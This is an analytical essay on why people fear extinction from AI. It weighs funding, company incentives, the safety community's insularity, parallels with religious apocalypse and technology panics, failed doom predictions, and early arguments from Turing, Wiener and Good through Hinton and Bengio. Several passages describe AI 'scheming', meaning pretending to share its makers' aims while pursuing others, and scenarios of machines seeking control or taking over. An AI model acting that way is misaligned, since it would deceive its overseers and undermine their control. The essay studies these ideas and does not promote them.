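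Transformer describes a subtler way that an AI company can benefit from warning of danger. The company's leaders say that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then argue that they must build it quickly, before someone less responsible does. An executive could sincerely believe all of this. Self-interest would then influence his belief in the danger less than his conclusion that his own company should hurry.

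### People with nothing to sell

People with no stake in AI companies worried about AI before those companies existed, which is evidence against the view that companies created the concern to sell AI. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, warned in 1960 of a coming catastrophe in which machines would dominate people, as Wang (2024) recalls in *Contesting AI Safety*. Bostrom published his paperclip example in a philosophy paper in 2003.

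Some of the companies grew out of the concern. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and is now among its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had moved in circles that discussed superintelligence before they started the company, and Torres says that they started it because of those ideas. On this account, belief in superintelligence led to the companies, which is the reverse of the sales theory. The order of events supports Torres's account at least for DeepMind, though the founders' belief could still have become good for business later.

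Others have given up jobs. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon left a leading AI company. Such a resignation is evidence that a person is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. Among those who stay in the field, the more alarmed aren't paid more. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community and is sceptical of it, said on *Episode 101* of Overthink that an alignment researcher at Anthropic might make $400,000 a year, while the people who want to halt AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. Someone who wanted to get rich from concern about extinction risk would do better to hold a moderate version of it and join a company.

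A critic can reply that a stake need not be financial, and Ng's list includes attention as well as investment. But everyone who argues about AI in public has a stake in attention, so it can't explain why some of them warn of extinction while others mock the idea. Coxon got an enormous audience and Yudkowsky and Soares sold a book, but Bender and Hanna sold a book too, Paris Marx hosts a podcast called "Tech Won't Save Us", and Ng has a newsletter. Nor does this explanation apply to someone who worries only in private.

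### Who pays for the worry

Nirit Weiss-Blatt focuses more on donors than on companies. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she names three: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who made billions in cryptocurrency and was later convicted of fraud. She holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars from a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants journalists who report a warning to say who issued it, what ideas shaped it, and who funds the work.

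She also blames the journalists' own incentives. A writer at The Guardian said its article on the worst cases for AI drew five times as many readers as its article on the best cases. An essay in the Financial Times about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on its website that day.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Donors from the same circle also fund much of the training of new researchers. Applications to one of these training programmes, MATS, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

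Money like this can affect what experts appear to think without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two equally able graduates disagree about AI. The worried one gets a fellowship, then a grant, then a job at a safety institute, while the other takes a job working on advertising software. Ten years later, a journalist looking for an expert on extinction risk calls the first graduate, because the second has never written a paper on it. The journalist will get the impression that nearly everyone who has studied the risk is worried. That is true, but partly because hardly anyone pays unworried people to study it.

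Something similar happens in every science. Cancer charities fund people who think cancer is a serious problem, and few people become oncologists believing otherwise. Funding becomes suspect when the funder needs a particular answer, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research on smoking. The important question is therefore whether donors would keep supporting a researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny. Transformer published a long criticism of the safety field while getting most of its funding from Coefficient, which is mildly encouraging, although the criticism did not extend to whether the risk deserves attention.

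Outsiders should also be able to look up who funds a researcher. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on web forums advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Concealing these links makes it harder to check for bias, and people who conceal them can hardly complain when others suspect the worst.

The claim that the field depends on a few billionaires is also becoming outdated. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study posted on LessWrong that covers the field's publications and funding, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups and will want a return, so Ng's point about compliance businesses is stronger now than when he made it. Weiss-Blatt could answer that the donors helped to persuade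 the governments. Jacob Metcalf, who researches AI at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that non-profits from the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

### How a community makes knowledge

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published by Ahmed and four colleagues in the journal First Monday in 2024, examines the community's epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which it produces and certifies what it counts as knowledge. They began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving the field large sums of money. Ahmed had known people with these ideas since graduate school at Berkeley, where they were a tight-knit group at the edge of academic events, and she wanted to see what the money would do. She told Hendrix that she had asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the whole community dissolved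 within a year. The fund collapsed with FTX, but the community kept growing.

The study looks at four places where the community does its work, which Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed did the research, lists as follows:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

The authors argue that these activities support one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career to reduce the risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings she reads safety papers on the same forums. Each step is reasonable, and the people who advise her at each one already share the concern. Ahmed told Overthink about some of these steps. The career site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and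 neglected they are, and lists jobs for people who want to work on them. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and other researchers build on it quickly because they think time is short.

Some people add to the apparent size of the movement without necessarily sharing its beliefs. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Some professors treated the FTX money as an ordinary grant, used it to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and never asked what the donor was trying to promote.

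The study concludes that these overlapping groups form one "epistemic community", that its practices sustain it, and that members spread across companies, universities and policy organisations give it lasting influence. The authors think that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. They neither show that those claims are false nor accuse members of bad faith. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest". She agreed with a friend who moves between believers and sceptics that things could get really weird really soon, and that the community's work shouldn't all be thrown out.

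Outside the paper, Ahmed is more critical. She speaks of "manufactured urgency" and would like to ask prominent members in public what everyone stands to lose if those members are wrong. These are her opinions as an observer, and the study could not have established them because it has no comparison group. A description of how marine biologists recruit students, award prizes and read one another's papers would be much the same, so the study leaves open what gave rise to the concern.

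### The bubble

Epistemic cultures can differ in how easily outsiders find their mistakes. Critics with differing views, including some who share the concern, think that outsiders have trouble finding mistakes in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a worry from Ahmed's study, which it calls an ethnography, about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code under which researchers would publish their methods and materials so that strangers could check them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds methodological insularity in the fellowships that train newcomers, though it gives cost as one reason. A purely computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

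Transformer gives the fullest account of the social ties. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano is now head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, and his wife is a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. These ties don't imply wrongdoing, and the article's sources thought that people mostly handle such conflicts in good faith. But when funders, researchers and company staff in a few neighbourhoods share friends and offices, and are sometimes romantically involved, anyone who doubts a popular idea may have to do so in front of everyone they know.

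The article's best example of what can go wrong is research on "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. A group of researchers compared this work with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, where hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming, and that most of these authors already believed very powerful AI was near. People with that background may see scheming in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. The researchers take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. If they are right about the bias, it supports the inflation claim, because the errors would mostly overstate the danger.

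Safety researchers who avoid academic venues usually cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years anywhere else. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who shares the concern about extinction, has recorded other reasons. Some researchers told him that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, which is close to the critics' complaint that the community is closed.

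The community did not choose all of its isolation. Until quite recently, Krueger says, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and people whose papers nobody will take seriously tend to start their own forums. Scholars who study the AI safety community have done something similar. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of work on power in AI that had been hard to publish, and the issue's editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's articles. Her co-editor Metcalf blamed pressure in computing circles against criticising the community. They may well be right, but Ahmed's paper on a closed community was reviewed by like-minded colleagues, so it needs the same outside scrutiny it recommends.

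The division also appears in publications. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in safety and in AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, mostly stay within their own group, and that the links between the groups are fragile. Because both groups keep to themselves, the pattern can't show which has shut the other out.

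*Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the safety community dynamic yet insular, and follows Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in tracing its ideas back to eugenics. Rejecting the ideas because of that origin would be the genetic fallacy. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, and their beliefs don't make those methods invalid.

### Seventeen interviews

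From outside, everyone in the community can look as if they think alike. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean, a former physicist who works at the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports on his interviews with 17 of the community's experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. He told them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions as far as they could.

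They disagreed more than he had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, thought that current systems understand requests too well for the old arguments to hold, and that an AI would take over only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that untrustworthy AI would ruin confidence in banks and courts until the economy broke down. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it.

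Many of them also made the same criticisms as the critics. Eight called the field too insular, and nine thought it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments such as those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, and three complained that safety researchers were too close to these companies. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone.

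The interviews are good evidence that the community is not a sect with a single creed. They are weaker evidence on the belief that matters most here, that AI is an existential risk, and they show little about how many people hold it, because everyone McLean approached already accepted it at least to some extent. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would tend to increase disagreement, and nobody from MIRI was available, which removed some of the most pessimistic people.

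The variety of their reasons is hard to interpret. If Turner, Belrose and Hadfield reached their worries separately, most of the case for concern would remain even if one story, such as the paperclip machine, were refuted. But people who settled on the conclusion first and then looked for reasons could also end up with many different ones. McLean's list of questions didn't cover whether the reasons or the conclusion came first.

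Four of the 17 thought that too many people in the field adopt the views of a few leaders, so widespread agreement may rest on a handful of judgements. One of McLean's interviewees, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If he is right, some interviewees could not have followed McLean's instruction to set other people's opinions aside.

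## The view that AI fear repeats older apocalypses and technology panics

Some critics argue that people have always told one another the world is about to end, and that each generation attaches this story to whatever is new and frightening, which is now AI. If they are right, worried people did not need personal trauma or grant money to start believing in doom, because they grew up with the story.

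### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI*, published fourteen years before ChatGPT, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that the writers in both groups feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly one to replace it, and expect human beings to be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies.

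Geraci's subjects looked forward to all this. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagined a paradise in which technology would improve humanity.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to people who are afraid. Thelot starts from millenarianism, the belief that a violent upheaval will come before a perfect age. Millenarian stories have six stages in this account, and each has a counterpart in talk about AI:

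| Stage | In older prophecies | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | A corrupt and unhappy world | Imperfect bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | A warning that tells listeners to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and disaster, which only the worthy survive | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet, and humanity may perish | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
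| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | Researchers work out how to control the machine |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality |

The superintelligence also fits the role of the Antichrist, since it would deceive people and pretend to be kind. As for the chosen few, Thelot observes that the people who imagine the AI paradise are overwhelmingly Western and male, and that only those who could afford the technology would enter it. Thelot concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

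Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes odder parallels in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. One is a church that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered for the worship of an AI god. Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell", and calls Yudkowsky, who founded the site, "a kind of prophetic hero". He thinks people fall back on religious patterns, much as Valentine's father did, because they are afraid of death.

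But these examples are better evidence of hopes for AI than of fear of extinction. Levandowski wanted to worship AI. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the Basilisk on his site and said it had psychologically harmed some readers, whereas a prophet would normally spread his warnings of hell.

Thelot's table also combines the beliefs of people who disagree. The prophecy comes from optimists, who expect AI to free them from their bodies, and the existential risk comes from pessimists. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares believe neither, since they think companies can still choose not to build the machine and expect the cataclysm to leave no survivors. The comparison better fits people who hold both the hope and the fear, as many in the community do, and expect either extinction or a near-perfect world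 within a few decades.

### Real dangers with the same outline

To illustrate the stages, Thelot mentions an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Suppose astronomers found a real one on course for Earth. They would issue a warning that only a few specialists could check, frightened people would stop going to work, and humanity's survival would depend on a handful of engineers. The story would have nearly every stage in the table, even though the danger was real.

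Some dangers that people described in apocalyptic terms have turned out to be real. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* describes how people interpreted the pandemic this way, and the virus killed millions. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* says scholars have theorised climate change as a "secular or green eschatology" (an eschatology is a doctrine of how the world ends), and thermometer records show that the planet is warming.

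The resemblance between AI warnings and apocalyptic prophecies is evidence against AI risk only if false alarms resemble such prophecies more often than true ones do. They may to some extent, because someone who invents a danger can make it a good story, while many real dangers, such as high blood pressure, make dull ones. But the public mostly hears about dangers that someone has turned into a good story, whether or not they are real, so the difference is probably small among famous warnings.

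The comparison works better as an explanation of where the concern came from. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from Geraci's book published in ThePrint, traces the hope of salvation through technology to Christian theology. If the fear has the same source, AI researchers raised in a religion that sees time as cyclical should worry less than equally well-informed colleagues from Christian countries. A survey could test this, but it would have to account for researchers everywhere now reading the same papers.

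*Dreaming of the End of the World* (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near. About 8% said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by saying goodbye to relatives or taking out large loans they didn't expect to repay. The piece suggests that some people may enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, and contrasts them with climate scientists, who act as if they believe their own warnings.

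The resignations of Hinton and Coxon suggest that they, at least, sincerely fear AI. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher who expected Christ to return in 1844, were also sincere, and some of them left their crops unharvested.

### From radio crime to chatbots

Other critics compare the concern with the alarm that greeted earlier inventions. Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, has tried to explain why such alarm recurs. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would much rather their child listened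 to a radio play than looked at a phone.

Philosophers in ancient Greece had worried about writing, and people in the eighteenth century about novels. Orben names the pattern after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill for ever, and divides it into four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people become worried about what it does, usually to children.
2. Politicians take up the worry, often for their own advantage, and leave scientists to find a solution.
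3. Scientists start again from nothing, because they have no theory left over from the last technology.
4. Their research comes too slowly to guide policy, another technology becomes popular, and the worry moves on to that.

Orben explains the first stage using the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account of moral panics, in which people come to see a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values. Public accounts stereotype the threat, and editors, politicians and religious leaders say what should be done about it. Eventually the panic disappears or becomes less visible, sometimes quickly.

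Orben also points to technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one study, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is unstoppable. People who think this way tend to expect either a utopia or a disaster. AI industry leaders often sound like determinists, saying that someone will build superintelligence no matter what anyone else does.

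Orben says that widespread worry begins when a technology becomes popular, and public concern about AI grew quickly after ChatGPT. Orben's cycle can help explain why millions of people began to worry in 2023, but it doesn't explain why the people they got the idea from were worried. Wiener and Bostrom were writing about the danger long before there was a popular AI product.

People in a moral panic also tend to fear for others rather than themselves. Critics of the radio feared for children and did not expect to become addicted themselves, while people who predict extinction expect to die with everyone else. Some of them also build AI. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that this should make others hesitate to dismiss the concern as a fringe view, because these people understand AI best and have the most to lose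 from strict regulation. Ng and Andreessen would answer that some of them might also gain from strict regulation.

Orben also doesn't claim that every past worry was baseless. She does cite research on television that found no rise in aggression, which a US task force disregarded when it blamed violent programmes for violence in society. In other cases, people stopped asking about a technology because a newer one had caught their attention. She complains that societies investigate new technologies badly. Someone who agrees with her has reason to want better research on AI risk, but not yet to think the risk is imaginary.

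### Who expects the world to end

If some people are ready to believe in the end of the world, this should affect how they judge particular dangers. The psychologists Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026) tested this in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants. They then preregistered their hypothesis and analysis plan and gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

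Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and his colleagues suspected that the details mattered, and measured five dimensions, which UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* defines as follows:

- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come
- anthropogenic causality, or whether humans will cause it
- theogenic causality, or whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
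- personal control, or how much influence a person has over the outcome
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

In *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, Felton (2026) reports that 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Younger participants were more likely to think so, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

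The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a tenth of US GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government and the whole social order.

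Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was close rated the risks as more severe and were readier to support extreme measures. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk. Billet told DW that threats distress people less if they expect a utopia afterwards and believe that their own actions matter. But people who thought the end would be good also supported extreme measures, which the researchers could not explain.

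The five dimensions together explained about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variance in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Variance measures how widely people's answers are spread. Guessing a stranger's rating of a risk from their questionnaire answers would give a typical error about 8% smaller than always guessing the average. That is a respectable result in psychology, where few things predict anyone's opinions well, but most of the variation has other sources.

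The pattern held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The pattern is still a correlation, so some other trait could cause both the apocalyptic beliefs and the ratings.

This is reasonable evidence that a general outlook affects how the public judges global threats, but much weaker evidence about AI specialists. Only about a fifth of the main sample, or some 280 people, would have answered questions about technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The participants were also members of the public, and someone who knows little about AI has to judge it by their general sense of how the world is going. Specialists know more, but they might use that knowledge either to correct their outlook or to find better arguments for it, and a survey of the public can't show which they do.

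The direction of cause is also unclear. A researcher who has concluded from technical work that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 would say that the end is close and that humans will cause it, and would rate the risk from AI as severe. In a sample of such researchers the correlation would be very strong, but only because both answers would express the same belief. To avoid this, psychologists would have to ask AI specialists about ends unrelated to AI, such as divine judgement or nuclear war. If those who expect one of these also fear AI more than equally well-informed colleagues do, a general readiness to believe in the end is plausibly part of the explanation.

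The differences between groups don't settle the question either. Participants with no religion thought the end was further off than religious participants did, and Epstein describes LessWrong as almost entirely atheist. But LessWrong's members also tend to be young, and younger participants expected the end more than older ones did. Billet doesn't claim that the believers are mistaken. He says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that apocalyptic stories affect how people confront risks "whether or not any particular apocalyptic narrative is accurate".

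### Two hundred failed predictions

A simpler argument, which doesn't rely on psychology, is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives his own list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s writers called a population of four billion unsustainable, and it is now eight billion. Lewis considers fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong.

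Lewis's list includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis says Covid-19 killed seven million in three years, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The pundit predicted a terrible pandemic months before one arrived, so he is better described as right than wrong, even if his number was too high.

Lewis also makes a large exception for nuclear weapons. He accepts that they once posed a real existential risk, and says that governments reduced it by dismantling many of them. So a warning can be correct and still end up on a list of disasters that never happened, because people acted on it. Frazier makes fun of people who feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the quiet New Year doesn't show what would have happened without those repairs.

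Predictions of human extinction are also unusual because nobody could look back on a correct one. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 1% chance of extinction every year. After a century, about 366 would still have inhabitants. Historians on all 366 would report that every prediction of extinction had failed, just as historians would on planets that had never been in danger.

Survival may still be some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired at him. The prisoner would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed anything if they had hit him. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to humanity. If it does, someone who began with even odds between the safe and dangerous kinds of planet should be about 73% confident of being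 on a safe one after surviving a century. That is useful reassurance, but far less than 200 failures out of 200 seems to offer.

The number of people who predict doom makes no difference to this calculation. If 200 people predict that the world will end this century and it doesn't, humanity has survived one century, just as it would have if nobody had predicted anything. And the centuries before anyone built powerful AI are very weak evidence of what will happen once someone does.

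People survive smaller catastrophes and can check whether the predictions were right. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other experts warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. They were right, and governments took about half a century to start removing it. Frazier notes that later generations admire some people who warned about technology and laugh at others. The warnings that people can check therefore have a mixed record, as one would expect if some dangers are real.

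### Which warnings to count

Anyone who argues from a track record has to choose a reference class, the group of past predictions to count. Lewis's contains famine, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse, and Thelot's consists mainly of religious prophecies. A believer in AI risk would probably start instead with warnings from scientists about technologies they were developing themselves.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula, shows how much the choice matters. If *s* out of *n* past predictions came true, the rule puts the chance that the next one will come true at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). We can apply it first to religious prophecies. The Bible gives no precise date for the end of the world, but scholars kept trying to work one out, as History Today's *Millennialism* recounts. If we treat Thelot's list as 200 religious prophecies that all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/202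 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

For scientists' warnings about their own work, four well-known cases will do:

- In June 1945 physicists in Chicago who had worked on the atomic bomb warned, in the Franck Report, that its use would start an arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.
- In December 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. It did.
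- In 1974 biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The outbreaks they feared never came, perhaps partly because laboratories took precautions.
- In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and it didn't.

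Two of the four were right, so the rule gives 3/6, or 50%. The estimate is now about a hundred times higher, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Neither number is a usable estimate of the risk, because four famous cases are not a fair sample of what scientists have feared, and the two correct warnings were about arms races and infections. Only Teller's worry concerned the end of humanity, and he was wrong. Some warnings can't be counted as right or wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has run its Doomsday Clock since 1947, and the clock now stands at 85 seconds to midnight and takes rogue AI into account, according to Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*. The nuclear war it was meant to warn of hasn't happened, but that doesn't mean the physicists were wrong to think it possible.

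It is also unclear which past warnings the warnings about AI most resemble. Hinton and Bengio are like the Chicago physicists in that they helped create the technology they warn about. But Yudkowsky has spent his career on theory, and the superintelligence all three worry about does not exist yet, whereas the physicists were writing about a bomb they had nearly finished.

A better way to choose a comparison is to ask how people arrived at their prediction. The failure of Miller's prediction showed that he could not calculate the end of the world from the Book of Daniel. It showed nothing about asteroid predictions, which astronomers make by other methods. Climate scientists have earned more trust than Miller because they also made smaller predictions, about how fast the planet would warm, and most of those have held up well. Anyone who compares AI researchers to climate scientists should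 be able to point to smaller predictions the researchers got right, and anyone who compares them to Miller should be able to show that they reason as he did.

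## The view that people worry because of the arguments

Most people who worry about AI extinction risk say they came across an argument for it, looked for a mistake and didn't find one. If that is why they worry, some people should have reached the same concern before there was a community to spread it, and experts outside that community should have become concerned when the facts about AI changed.

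### Before there were forums

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave two talks on BBC radio about thinking machines. He reasoned that if a machine could think at all, it might think better than people do. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass human beings. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He thought this would probably happen within a thousand years if it happened at all. Some scholars think he was gently mocking people who feared for their own importance, while others think he meant the forecast sincerely and added a joke.

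By 1960 the argument had most of its modern parts. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from checkers-playing machines that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that a machine that learns can find strategies its designer did not foresee, and that if it also works much faster than people, it can finish the job before anyone understands what it is doing.

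Wiener then considered what such a machine might do with the wrong goal. A factory set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned he should have stopped it. A machine that prepared for nuclear war by playing war games could find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country, if the scoring didn't match what the country wanted. Wiener compared these cases to "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they need to be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

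The bottle factory is a forerunner of Bostrom's paperclip machine, though it ends in bankruptcy rather than extinction. Wiener also thought the human brain was far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and he expected it to keep some advantage for a long time.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

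Good was hopeful at the time, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to an autobiographical note quoted by the New Statesman (2023). He thought international competition made a machine takeover impossible to prevent, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000.

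Turing, Wiener and Good wrote decades before LessWrong existed, so an account of the concern that begins there starts too late. But Turing knew both of the others. He had worked with Good on German naval codes during the war and had met Wiener in England in 1947. Turing and Wiener also both mention Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would come to rule them. Critics who blame fiction for the concern can fairly point to Butler, but Wiener's argument about speed doesn't depend on the novel.

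If good arguments produce the concern, it is harder to explain why they persuaded so few people for so long. The arguments were in print by 1966. More than forty years later, in 2009, the main American association of AI researchers asked a panel of experts to consider such fears, and the panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusions.

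Believers can answer that the argument is only about what would happen if somebody built a machine more capable than people. Someone who expects this to happen in 2300 can accept every step without worrying. On this view, experts became worried when they began to expect such a machine sooner.

### Two late converts

Geoffrey Hinton's account of his own change of mind fits this view. He had spent his career on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, and knew that some people expected machines to become smarter than humans. When he left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he no longer thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away."

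Hinton gave two technical reasons. The first was that backpropagation, which trains a network by adjusting each connection according to its share in an error, might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does. The largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held far more facts than any one person knows. The second was that a thousand copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections. People have to pass on what they know in words, which is much slower.

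Both are reasons to expect very capable machines sooner, but they don't show that such machines would harm anyone. Hinton's case for harm relies on the older argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek more control.

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which many researchers had thought decades or even centuries away, could arrive "within a few years or decades". He argues that the brain is a biological machine, so people could in principle build an artificial one that matches it. A digital mind could then surpass people, because it can copy itself and exchange information much faster than they can talk. Nobody knows how to make sure its goals would match its makers', and one careless or malicious group would be enough to cause a disaster.

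The cases of Bengio and Hinton are good evidence for the view that arguments cause the concern. Both were already famous, so they didn't need to voice concern about AI to make a career. The conclusion was also unwelcome, because it meant that their own life's work might be dangerous. Bengio has said that researchers find this hard to face, and Hinton said that part of him regretted what he had done.

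But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and wasn't persuaded. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The progress of 2022 and 2023 therefore didn't settle the matter even among researchers of equal standing. They may disagree because of technical judgement, temperament or their employers (LeCun worked for Meta at the time), and any of these could have misled LeCun as easily as Hinton or Bengio.

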